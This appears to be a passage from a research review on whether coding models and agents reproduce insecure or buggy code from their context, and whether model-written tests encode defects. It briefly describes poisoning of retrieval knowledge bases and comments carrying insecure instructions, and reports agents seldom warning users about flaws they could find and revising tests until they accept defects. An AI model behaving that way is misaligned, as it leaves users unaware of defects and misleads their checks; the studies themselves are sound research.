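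In the second row, the chatbots had their own earlier code in the context, and that code was nearly always vulnerable. Yet fewer of their answers were vulnerable than when they were asked to write a secure server from scratch, which is the opposite of what copying from the context would produce. But the follow-up also gave them a second attempt and told them to improve existing code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having vulnerable code in the context.

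The first row also shows why the experiment needs a control. Suppose an experimenter put the vulnerable server in the prompt, asked for another one, and found the weakness in 76 of 80 answers. This would look like copying, but the chatbots produced the weakness at the same rate with no code to copy. With a starting rate of 95%, the planted defect could add at most 5 percentage points, so a small context effect would be weak evidence about the model's tendency to copy.

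### Separating the two sources

To estimate both contributions, an experimenter can plant some defects that are common in training data and others that are rare. In `sum_first`, the common defect could be `range(n - 1)` and the rare one could be `range(n - 3)`, which leaves out the last three values. The percentages below, which are invented, show how often the new function contains each defect. The first row repeats the figures from the earlier example of a context effect.

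| | Absent from the context | Present in the context | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common in training:** `range(n - 1)` | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| **Rare in training:** `range(n - 3)` | 1% | 13% | 12 points |

With the correct `sum_first` in the context, the model writes the common defect 14 points more often than the rare one. This difference is an estimate of training's contribution. The rare defect gives the clearest evidence of copying, because the model almost never writes it without having read it. The experimenter can use the same control outputs for both rows by counting each defect separately.

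Whether the context matters more for the common defect or the rare one depends on the scale. If the effects of training and context added up, the common defect would appear in 27% of outputs when it was in the context (a 1% base rate, plus 14 points for training and 12 for context). The invented model reaches 35%, which suggests that it copies familiar defects more readily. On the odds scale, the context matters more for the rare defect, because reading the defect multiplies the odds of writing it by about 15, compared with about 3 for the common one. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

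The experiments in this section mostly cover the "absent" column, measuring how often models write a defect they haven't read in their context. This baseline is necessary for interpreting any later result, but it can't show how much more often the models would write the defect after reading it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues come closest to comparing the two rows of that column. Experiments that compare vulnerable and patched examples in the prompt vary the context instead.

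Using real code makes it hard to vary the two factors separately, because old mistakes tend to have old code around them. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) has this problem with deprecated functions, which a library's developers have replaced and advise against using. The models' use of them differed significantly depending on whether the prompt came from an outdated function or an up-to-date one. The outdated code may have suggested the old call, or the model may have remembered the whole function. With mutants, the experimenter can put either defect into the same program. Fresh mutants also prevent the model from recalling that exact program, though `range(n - 1)` is still a familiar kind of mistake.

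The experimenter still has to find out which defects are familiar to the model. If the training data is public, the experimenter can count similar code in it. If not, how often the model writes the defect after correct code is a rough substitute, but the experimenter should measure this on separate tasks. Otherwise, a defect could be classed as "rare" because the model happened to avoid it in a few outputs, and its rate would probably rise on the next run even if the context had no effect.

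Rare defects also tend to look stranger. A model might copy `range(n - 3)` less often than `range(n - 1)` because it detects the defect more easily, which would make the context effect look smaller for rare defects. To control for this, the experimenter could ask the model directly about each defect in a separate conversation, then compare common and rare defects that it detects equally often.

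## Do insecure patterns in a repository spread into newly generated code?

In 2024 the security vendor Snyk published a single example in which GitHub Copilot suggested a vulnerable database query after a neighbouring file contained a similar one. Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether this happens more generally. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI-written code that also contains new experiments, found no significant effect of showing models vulnerable functions. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, found that adding one insecure function to the context raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points. The studies asked for very different code and checked it in different ways, which helps reconcile their results.

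### A different function in the same style

Wu and colleagues took 200 vulnerable functions from BigVul, a collection of real security bugs in C and C++ with their fixes. The functions covered 75 CWE types, and none was longer than 2,000 characters. Six models received the vulnerable version in one condition and the patched version, as a matched control, in the other.

The model was instructed to study the function and then write one that solved a different problem in a different domain, with different names but in the same programming style. A language model then judged the new function. It was given the original function's type of weakness and instructed to end its analysis with YES or NO.

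Many weaknesses have little opportunity to reappear under such a request. For example, the original function might copy a network message into a buffer (a fixed block of memory) without checking the message's length. If the model is then asked for a function that averages temperature readings, the new code may not need to copy anything into a buffer, in which case it can't repeat the mistake.

| Model | Weakness found after patched code | After vulnerable code | Difference (points) | p |
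|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | 1.0 | 0.920 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | 4.5 | 0.419 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | 5.5 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 | 0.689 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | 3.0 | 0.617 |

All six models did slightly worse after vulnerable code, by 3.3 points on average, although Wu and colleagues concluded that models don't learn vulnerabilities from the code in their context. If the models' results were independent, all six would do worse by chance only once in 64 experiments, but they are not fully independent because all six models read the same 200 functions.

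The changes were not symmetrical, although the researchers also argued that they were. The judge found the weakness only after the vulnerable version in 287 cases, about 50% more than the roughly 187 cases (an average of 31.2 per model) in which it found the weakness only after the patched version.

These counts don't fit the table either. They imply 100 more weak outputs after vulnerable code, but the table's rates imply only 39 more (584 compared with 545, out of 1,200 in each condition). At least one set of figures must be wrong or count something else.

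The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which ignores that the outputs come in pairs. For a model with the average counts, McNemar's test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(47.8 - 31.2)^2}{47.8 + 31.2} \approx 3.5,$$

just short of the 3.84 needed for significance. Pooling all six models raises the statistic to 21.1, which would be overwhelming evidence if the 1,200 pairs were independent. But pooling uses every function six times. If all the models reacted to each function in the same way, there would be only 200 independent pairs, and the statistic would fall back to 3.5. And if the table is right and only the figure of 187 is wrong, even the pooled statistic is just 2.8. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a clear effect and with none.

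Sample size matters more than the choice of test. With 200 functions per condition and a base rate near 45%, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. Pairing would have reduced that difference only to about 12 points. An effect of 6 points, like the one Yu and colleagues report, would usually go undetected in any one model.

### One insecure function beside a safeguard

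Yu and colleagues built CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks based on published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the vulnerable code, typically about ten lines, and asked a model to write a replacement from a description of what the code should do. The description did not mention any attack or defence.

They then ran functional tests and a working exploit on each output. They had already confirmed that the exploit succeeded against the original vulnerable code and failed against the patched version. They had also checked that a program that refuses every request fails the functional tests, so a model could not score as secure by writing useless code.

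When six models saw only the file they were editing, 56.9% of their outputs passed the functional tests. Only 12.6% of all outputs passed and also withstood the exploit, while 44.3% passed but were exploitable. These rates are the baseline for measuring the effect of also showing the models code from the rest of the project.

Repository code in a model's context can make the code it writes more or less secure. In the image library libjpeg-turbo, the function that reads GIF files failed to reject images with a width or height of zero, which could crash the program through a division by zero. The library's other image readers checked for this. GPT-5.4 wrote exploitable code in every run with four kinds of context that lacked such a check. When a search method retrieved the Targa image reader, which had one, the model copied the check and wrote secure code in every run.

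Yu and colleagues call such a check a safeguard, meaning code in the repository that enforces or defines the security rule the new code needs. An insecure exemplar handles the same untrusted input without protection, and an attacker can exploit it in the same way. Of the 145 tasks, 74 had at least one insecure exemplar in the repository, none of them written by the researchers.

One experiment measured the effect of an exemplar by inserting it at a random position in a reference context that contained the safeguards and the path of the untrusted data. Across three models, correct but exploitable code became 6.3 points more common, even though the models could still copy the safeguard from the context. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position added only 0.6 points, so extra length explains little of the effect. In the context chosen by the best ordinary search method, an exemplar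 added 4.8 points.

The 6.3-point difference is less certain than the design suggests, for two reasons. This comparison was not among the 18 the researchers specified in advance, and they treat it as exploratory. An exemplar also shows the model how to process the input, so some of the extra exploitable programs might otherwise have failed the functional tests. In that case, the exemplar would have turned broken code into working but insecure code, without necessarily making secure code less common.

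### Taking safeguards away

Safeguards had effects of similar size. The table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues removed one type from the reference context.

| Removed from the context | Change in the share of correct and secure code |
|---|---|
| Safe function that the project provides for the operation | −8.1 points |
| Code that validates input | −6.7 points |
| Rule defining what the project allows | −5.2 points |
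| Conditions that calling code must meet | −3.9 points |

Replacing the removed code with irrelevant code of equal length caused nearly the same drops as deleting it, so the content of the safeguards mattered, not their length. Of the outputs that stopped being secure, 56% to 62% still worked but were exploitable. The rest stopped working, which suggests that some safeguards also helped the model write functioning code.

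Models recognised safeguards partly by their names. Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository lowered scores by 3.1 points. Placing a safeguard in the middle of the context lowered scores by only 0.6 points when the context was 4,000 tokens long, but by 5.9 points when it was 64,000 tokens long.

A larger context can also bring in more bad examples. With one search method, the share of secure code rose from 13.5% with no retrieved code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of it, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000 tokens. The share of contexts containing an insecure example grew from 41% at 8,000 tokens to 90% at 32,000. Other things changed as the context grew, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the reference context did little harm.

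### How the insecure code went wrong

Yu and colleagues labelled all 21,945 correct but exploitable outputs from their main experiment. An output could have more than one label. The last two columns compare methods that search for code useful to the task with methods designed to improve security.

| Label | Meaning | Share of exploitable outputs | Per 100 outputs, ordinary search | Per 100 outputs, security-aware search |
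|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The context lacked an adequate safeguard | 44% | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Imitated | The output closely resembled an insecure exemplar | 19% | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Unused | A safeguard was present, but the model ignored it | 16% | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Knowledge | The model omitted a general defence that needs no project code | 13% | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Misused | The model called the safeguard, but the exploit still worked | 10% | 4.0 | 9.4 |
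| Other | For example, a defence against the wrong attack | 6% | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Imitation therefore accounts for a substantial minority of the problem, though the 19% figure is rough. The label required only that the output's structure resemble an exemplar in the context, and a manual check found that about a quarter of these labels were wrong. Programs that do the same job can also look alike without one being a copy of the other. The insertion experiment is better evidence that exemplars cause harm.

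Supplying a safeguard changes many failures from "missing" to "unused" or "misused". A task from the medical records system OpenEMR shows both problems. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because the page that saved amendments didn't check for the right permission. The correct check appeared only in a different file, `demographics.php`. Neighbouring pages for listing and printing amendments had no check, and the file being edited checked an unrelated permission.

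| Context | Secure outputs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Only the file being edited | 0 |
| Any of the ordinary search methods | 3 at most |
| General security advice | 1 |
| Code along the path of the untrusted data | 6 |
| Reference context with the correct check | 12 |

Similarity searches tended to retrieve the unprotected neighbouring pages because they looked most like the missing code. When given general advice, models sometimes checked only that the user had logged in, which didn't stop the attacker, who had also logged in. In other cases they required administrator rights, which locked out legitimate clinicians. Even when the reference context included the correct check, four outputs applied it only after the program had processed the request.

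### Searching for security instead of similarity

The eleven ordinary search methods changed the share of functionally correct code by between −4.8 and +8.2 points. They changed the share of secure code by only −1.1 to +3.7 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. These methods look for code that resembles the task or that the task needs to call, and a permission rule in another part of the project often fits neither description.

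Yu and colleagues tested two methods that search for security information. One of them, CodeGuarder, from *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), adds security knowledge from outside the project, such as a warning that C's `sprintf` function can write past the end of a buffer. Without that warning, a model that retrieves an example containing `sprintf` may use the function too.

The other method, source-sink slicing, traces untrusted data from where it enters the program to sensitive operations, such as writing to a database. It gives the model the code on that path and any checks that guard it.

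CodeGuarder raised the share of secure code by 4.2 points, just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). Source-sink slicing raised it by 5.5 points (p = 0.006), a little under half of the 12.2 points gained from the hand-selected reference context. Removing the checks from the slices eliminated most of the gain. CodeGuarder did slightly better on memory errors, where general advice often applies, while slicing did better on access control, with 9.3% secure outputs compared with 3.1%.

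Agents choose their own context, but they mostly searched the same way ordinary search methods did. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs by Claude Code and SWE-agent, an open research agent. The agents read the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks with an insecure exemplar, they read an insecure exemplar in 43% to 51% of runs. Only 9% of their search queries included a security concept.

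Agents that read and used a safeguard wrote secure code in 34.5% of runs, compared with 12.7% when they never found one. But in 41% of the runs where agents found a safeguard, they didn't use it, and only 15.8% of those runs produced secure code. When agents had read an exemplar, 61.6% of their outputs were correct but exploitable, compared with 48.4% when they hadn't. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the insertion experiment because the agents chose what to read, and tasks that lead agents to an exemplar may also be harder to solve securely.

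### How a noisy oracle hides an effect

Yu and colleagues also ran static analysers on the 28,984 outputs that passed the functional tests in their main experiment. The analyser and exploit results differed for 36.8% of them.

| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyser raised no alarm** | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| **Analyser raised an alarm** | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The analysers missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke, including some with off-by-one errors in their bounds checks. They also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the exploits. Some of those warnings may be correct, because on a sample of 40 tasks, variants of the original attack broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted it.

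The search method that looked best also depended on the oracle. CodeGuarder looked best under static analysis, while source-sink slicing looked best when the code was tested with exploits. Static analysis can rate code as safer only because it looks defensive.

Errors like these shrink the difference between two conditions. If an oracle detects a share $H$ of the truly weak outputs and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the others, then

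$$\text{observed difference} = (H - F) \times \text{true difference},$$

provided that $H$ and $F$ are the same in both conditions. For the static analysers, using the exploits as the standard, $H - F$ is 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33. A true effect of 6.3 points would therefore look like about 2 points.

The accuracy of the judge in Wu and colleagues' experiment is unknown, but in another test in the same paper, the six models were poor at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.61 and 0.66. If the judge was as noisy as the static analysers, the observed average of 3.3 points would correspond to a true effect of about 10.

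### The same neighbour in a secure and an insecure version

Yu and colleagues compared an insecure exemplar with irrelevant code, not with a repaired version of itself. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared insecure and repaired code using current agents. They took 20 tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. As in CASE-Bench, an agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known vulnerability. They prepared two copies of each project, one with secure versions of similar code elsewhere and one with insecure versions.

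One task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, required the agent to add two bytes to a file path. A function for another type of card already did this. Its secure version began with a check that there was room:

```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2) { /* report an error and stop */ }
p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id / 256);
```

GPT-5.6 Sol found the function in both copies of the project and followed it. In the sample run from the secure copy, the model included the check, and the exploit failed. In the run from the insecure copy, it left out the check, and the exploit crashed the program.

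Across all 20 tasks, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs were secure when similar code in the project was secure, compared with 42% when that code was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five agents and was at least 25 for each. The sample is small, and the researchers chose these tasks because the project contained similar code to follow. They also counted an output as functionally correct as long as the project compiled, so some secure outputs may not have worked.

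In a second experiment, the agents had less need for the existing code because the new application didn't depend on it. Three agents built web applications in a project that already contained other, unrelated ones, and the researchers tested the new applications with functional tests and exploits. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, compared with having no existing applications. Secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points between the two conditions.

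Insecure neighbours had little consistent effect when their weaknesses couldn't occur in the new application. When the neighbours contained only one type of weakness, the new applications mainly gained weaknesses of that type. The models therefore seem to reproduce particular patterns, whereas Codex in 2021 wrote worse code after buggy solutions to unrelated problems. Ordinary bugs could still cause a general decline, but this experiment did not vary them.

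When Sun and colleagues later asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without being asked, no agent warned the user about the flaw in more than 11.8% of cases, and three of the five never did. There is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 69.9%, and the researchers asked for the review in the same conversation as the task.

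### Why the studies differ

| Study | What the model wrote | What changed in the context | Oracle | Harm from insecure code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A function on another subject | Vulnerable instead of patched function | Model judge | 3.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Missing code in a real project | One exemplar added beside a safeguard | Tests and exploit | 6.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, web applications | A separate application | Insecure instead of secure neighbours | Tests and exploits | 7.8 |
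| Sun and colleagues, C and C++ | Missing code in a real project | Insecure instead of secure similar code | Compilation and exploit | 35.4 |

The first two results don't really conflict. For each model in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 10 points, and every interval includes 6.3. The experiment therefore could not distinguish a small effect from none. Its finding of "no significant effect" doesn't support the researchers' advice that developers can be confident about using these models on untrusted code.

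The 35-point gap, however, lies far outside all six intervals, most likely because the tasks differed. In the C and C++ projects, the agent had to write code that did nearly the same job as the code it could copy, whereas Wu and colleagues asked for something different. Sun and colleagues' own experiments also suggest this, because the gap was much smaller for independent web applications and weaknesses that didn't apply to the task had almost no consistent effect.

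Retrieval experiments also suggest that similarity matters. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that models wrote vulnerable code more often when the retrieved example was closer to the request. But the researchers had planted vulnerable examples that resembled the requests, so the closest examples were also more likely to be vulnerable. That could explain much of the correlation even if similarity itself had no effect.

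Wu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to use exactly the same techniques as the original function, including its approach to error handling "or lack thereof". They report consistent results across their prompts, which counts against the explanation based on the task. However, they give only one set of rates, and the same judge and sample size would have limited this test too.

A safeguard in the context may explain why Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect than Sun and colleagues did in C and C++. In the Yu study, the model could read a secure pattern and an insecure one together. In the Sun study, changing the similar code from secure to insecure both removed good examples and added bad ones, so the gap combines two effects that CASE-Bench measures separately.

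### An insecure example and an instruction to be insecure

A model shown an insecure example can still write safer code, and its instructions affect how closely it follows the example. In Sun and colleagues' study, telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gap in how often they wrote secure code between secure and insecure C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 percentage points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

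In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. Agents seemed to rely less on all existing code instead of sorting good patterns from bad ones. *Comment Traps* (2025) found a similar limit with ordinary defects in commented-out code. Such code led GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor to write more defects, and an explicit instruction to ignore it reduced them by at most 21.84%.

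A comment can also contain an insecure instruction. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten small open models 700 unfinished web functions with such comments. One instruction was to run whatever operating-system command a visitor named in the web request. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of outputs contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks.

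That difference is not a context effect in the sense used here, because the two conditions contained different tasks. A function that runs a visitor's commands is dangerous almost however the model writes it. The result also does not show that models imitate insecure code, because the models were following instructions in a comment, and nothing in the prompt indicated that an attacker had written it rather than the programmer they were helping.

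## Do tests written by a model treat the defect as correct behaviour?

A test runs a function on some input and compares the result with an expected value, in a line called an assertion. A model that writes the test therefore has to decide what the function ought to return. It can work this out from the docstring or from the code, and for the defective `sum_first`, which leaves out the nth value, the two give different answers:

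```python
assert sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 5     # what the code returns
assert sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 13    # what the docstring describes
```

The second assertion fails at once and reveals the defect. The first encodes the defect as correct behaviour, so it passes and the programmer sees no sign of trouble. It will fail only when somebody repairs the loop, and that person may then mistake the repair for a new bug.

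### Running both sets of tests on both programs

A test can pass on the mutant without encoding the defect, because its input may never reach the defective code. To check for this, the experimenter also runs each test on the original program.

| Assertion | On the mutant | On the original | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Encodes the defect |
| `sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 13` | Fails | Passes | Reveals the defect |
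| `sum_first([6, 0], 2) == 6` | Passes | Passes | Can't tell the programs apart |
| `sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 15` | Fails | Fails | Wrong about both programs |

As a matched control, the experimenter also needs a second set of tests, which the model writes after reading the original code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, made this full comparison with real bugs. They had 11 models write tests from the buggy and the fixed versions of 318 Java methods in Defects4J, then ran every test on both versions.

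| Result | Tests written from buggy code | Tests written from fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Reveals the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |

These percentages are small because most tests never reach the bug. Among tests that could tell the two versions apart, about 57% encoded the bug when the model had read the buggy code, compared with 5% when it had read the fixed code.

One bug was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores them as different types, but the buggy version returned false. After reading that version, a model wrote a test that expected false.

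The fall in revealing tests probably has two causes. Some tests have the right input but the wrong expected value. Others may lack the input, because a fix often adds code for a special case, and a model that sees only the defective code has less reason to test that case. A mutant with one changed operator would mostly avoid the second problem, since a model has reason to test much the same inputs whether it reads the mutant or the original.

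When models reasoned before answering, the share of distinguishing tests that encoded the bug rose from 45% to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63% to 68% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Models that wrote more revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write more encoding tests from buggy code (r = 0.90 for counts and 0.72 for percentages). A model that is better at working out what code does will also be better at this when the code is buggy.

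*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of tests that pass on incorrect code to measure how far that code misleads a model. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, this measure would have greatly overstated the problem, because about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed version and so were valid.

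### Whether models use the description when they also have the code

When a model is given only the code, that code may be its only guide to what the function should do. Huang and colleagues therefore varied the code and the task description separately, using 11 older models and three sets of programming problems. They counted a test as correct if it passed on the correct program. The table gives averages over the three sets, some calculated from the results for each set.

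| What the model read | Correct tests |
|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0% |

Adding correct code to the description barely improved the models' scores, but adding incorrect code lowered them by 25 points. When the prompt contained the incorrect code, the models did no better with the description than without it.

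Huang and colleagues also tried real projects, where tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs and tests written from incorrect code detected 7.1%. That result is weaker, since it rests on 41 of 993 tasks, which the researchers chose because the models had written at least one correct test for each.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve programming problems. They kept the faulty solutions and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the researchers discarded easy faults. The faults also came from tasks that models had already got wrong, so the same misunderstanding could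 affect the tests.

Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the description to the faulty code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average. When the model was asked to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests, detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone.

Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded whether a test's input made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, regardless of the value the test expected. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to have such an input, yet they detected the most faults. The tests written from faulty code therefore often had a suitable input but the wrong expected value, like the assertion that `sum_first` should return 5. Differences in the number of tests, or in how much of the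 code they ran, didn't explain the result.

### Judging assertions that already exist

An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), fixed the test input to isolate the expected value. It took tests with correct assertions from 24 Java projects, showed models either the original code or a mutant, and asked whether each assertion was correct. The table shows how often each model accepted the correct assertion when the prompt included the whole class and its documentation. The researchers added GPT-5-mini in a later replication.

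| Model | With the original code | With the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model accepted the same correct assertion less often after reading the mutant. The researchers conclude that assertions from language models mainly capture what a program does rather than what it should do, but their evidence comes from the judging task. The models wrote their own assertions only for correct code, where the actual and intended behaviour are the same.

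The question was also ambiguous. An assertion that expects 13 does fail on the defective `sum_first`, so a model could call it incorrect and mean only that it doesn't match the code. Acceptance rates with the original code were low for a different reason, which is that the older models sometimes rejected a valid assertion as too vague to be useful.

Names gave the models some information about what the code was meant to do. For example, the test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath` alone shows that the code should raise an error. When the researchers replaced test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points.

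### What happens to these tests later

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed defect-encoding tests through the history of three large Python projects. They planted mutants in 145 past pull requests and kept the mutants that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty change, with up to six attempts to make the test pass and cover the changed lines.

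| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the defect | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the defect | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Encoding tests that still accepted the defect at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Defects behind encoding tests that a developer's test later caught | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

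In one SciPy example, the mutation reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that checked for this error as the correct result.

The procedure partly explains the large gap between the first two rows. If the model first writes the assertion with 13, the test fails and the model has to revise it until it passes, which is easiest to do by changing 13 to 5. Tools of this kind normally discard any test that still fails, so they can't keep a test that reveals the defect. Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed when the attempts ran out, and every revealing test in the table is one of these. Zhao and colleagues also found that revising failed tests produced more tests that encode the bug than tests that reveal it. Three rounds added an average of 32 encoding tests per model but only 18 revealing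 ones.

The researchers put the same mutation back into each later version of the project for as long as it still fitted, so an encoding test's result was unlikely to change. Most tests that dropped out did so because developers had rewritten the mutated code. The survival figures therefore show that ordinary development rarely exposes such a test, but they don't measure how long a real bug would last, because users may notice and report it.

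### When recording current behaviour is the task

Writing the assertion with 5 can be reasonable. Regression tests are meant to record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change alters it. Suppose a programmer is about to reorganise the file that contains `sum_first` and asks for tests that capture its present behaviour. If other code already makes up for the missing value, the programmer needs a test that asserts 5. The assertion is then right, though the model should ideally mention that 5 contradicts the docstring.

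If the programmer asks for tests that check `sum_first` against its docstring, the same assertion is wrong. A plain request to "write unit tests" leaves open which kind of test is wanted. Zhao and colleagues used such a request, so some of their encoding tests may reflect a fair reading of the task. That defence is weaker for the experiments that supplied a task description, because the models had a statement of the intended behaviour and made little use of it.

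The argument that such tests protect established behaviour is also weak for newly written code. Charoosaei and colleagues ran the encoding tests on the code as it was before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the behaviour that the test accepted had not existed before the change, so there was no established behaviour to protect. Huang and colleagues similarly write that tests written from code are useful for protecting mature programs but are more likely to "bake in" errors early in development.

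An experimenter can test the defence by giving the model the same mutant under two separate instructions, one to record what the function does and one to check it against the docstring. A model that is only following instructions should write 5 for the first and 13 for the second. Existing results suggest that changing the wording may not stop models from following the code. In the 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, and its judgements still mostly followed the code. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for bugs, then write tests as if all of them were fixed. With the buggy code still in the prompt, 3.85% of the tests encoded the bug, almost the same as before.

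A test that fails on defective code can also alert the user to the defect, but the user won't see the test if the tool deletes failing tests.

### Writing tests from requirements instead of code

The alternative is to keep the code out of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues first had a model read the buggy method and write a docstring for its intended behaviour. The model then wrote tests from the docstring and the surrounding class, without the body of the method. The table gives the average number of tests per model.

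| What the model read when writing tests | Encode the bug | Reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 |
| Buggy code and the docstring | 146 | 122 |
| Docstring only | 113 | 187 |
| Docstring only, written after a search for mistakes | 87 | 230 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 |
| Fixed code, for comparison | 16 | 304 |

The docstring helped much more when the code was removed. Removing the code without supplying a docstring also reduced the number of tests that treated the defect as correct, but many of the remaining tests were guesses that failed on both versions of the code.

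A docstring written from buggy code can still describe the correct behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote docstrings after searching for mistakes, and two people checked them. Of 318 docstrings, 198 described the corrected behaviour, 48 preserved the bug and 72 did neither. So the model could often infer what the method should do, perhaps from its name and the rest of the class. It may also have remembered the fixed code, since Defects4J is public. The 48 docstrings that preserved the bug accounted for more than half of the methods with a test that encoded the bug, which shows the limit of deriving requirements from the code under test.

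Tests based on requirements that don't come from the code avoid treating its defects as correct behaviour. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote plain-language requirements for ten Defects4J bugs and asked five models to write Java code that computes the expected results, without showing them the source code. For four of the five models, the results agreed more often with the researchers' own reading of the requirement than with the project's implementation. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, agreed with the researchers' reading 88.9% of the time and with the implementation 85.9% of the time.

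That gap looks small because the researchers' reading and the implementation agreed on 95.8% of the test cases, so it could not have exceeded 4.2 points. A more serious limit is that Ma and Eistv wrote each requirement after seeing how developers had fixed the bug, so it covered the behaviour that mattered. An ordinary requirement might leave that behaviour out.

In the 2026 study, Konstantinou and colleagues weakened the task descriptions for one set of problems, for example by making the wording vague. Tests written from the weakened descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the full description and the faulty code.

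## Do coding agents report defects that nobody asked them to look for?

An agent that writes `mean_first` can also run it. If the function calls `sum_first` and the agent tests it on the values 5, 8, 2 with n = 2, it returns 2.5 instead of 6.5. A model completing code at the cursor never receives this evidence of the defect. The agent can then open `sum_first`, correct the loop and describe the problem in its final report.

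An agent can therefore show in several places that it has noticed a defect. It may run `sum_first` separately on a short list, or write in its reasoning that the loop stops too early. But many users read only the final report and perhaps the diff. A corrected `range(n)` is easy to miss in the diff, and a user who sees it may not realize that earlier results from `sum_first` were wrong.

Sun and colleagues came close to measuring unprompted reports. They found that each agent warned the user about a flaw in its own code in at most 11.8% of cases. Several larger experiments from 2026 test related skills.

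### Agents that are told to look for bugs

Most benchmarks for coding agents start from a user's report of what is going wrong. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a whole project and asked them to find and fix all its bugs. The 100 projects contained 4,068 bugs that their maintainers later fixed. The researchers kept a bug only if three language models all judged that someone could discover it from the project alone. An agent got credit for a bug if the hidden tests for it passed and the project's existing tests still passed.

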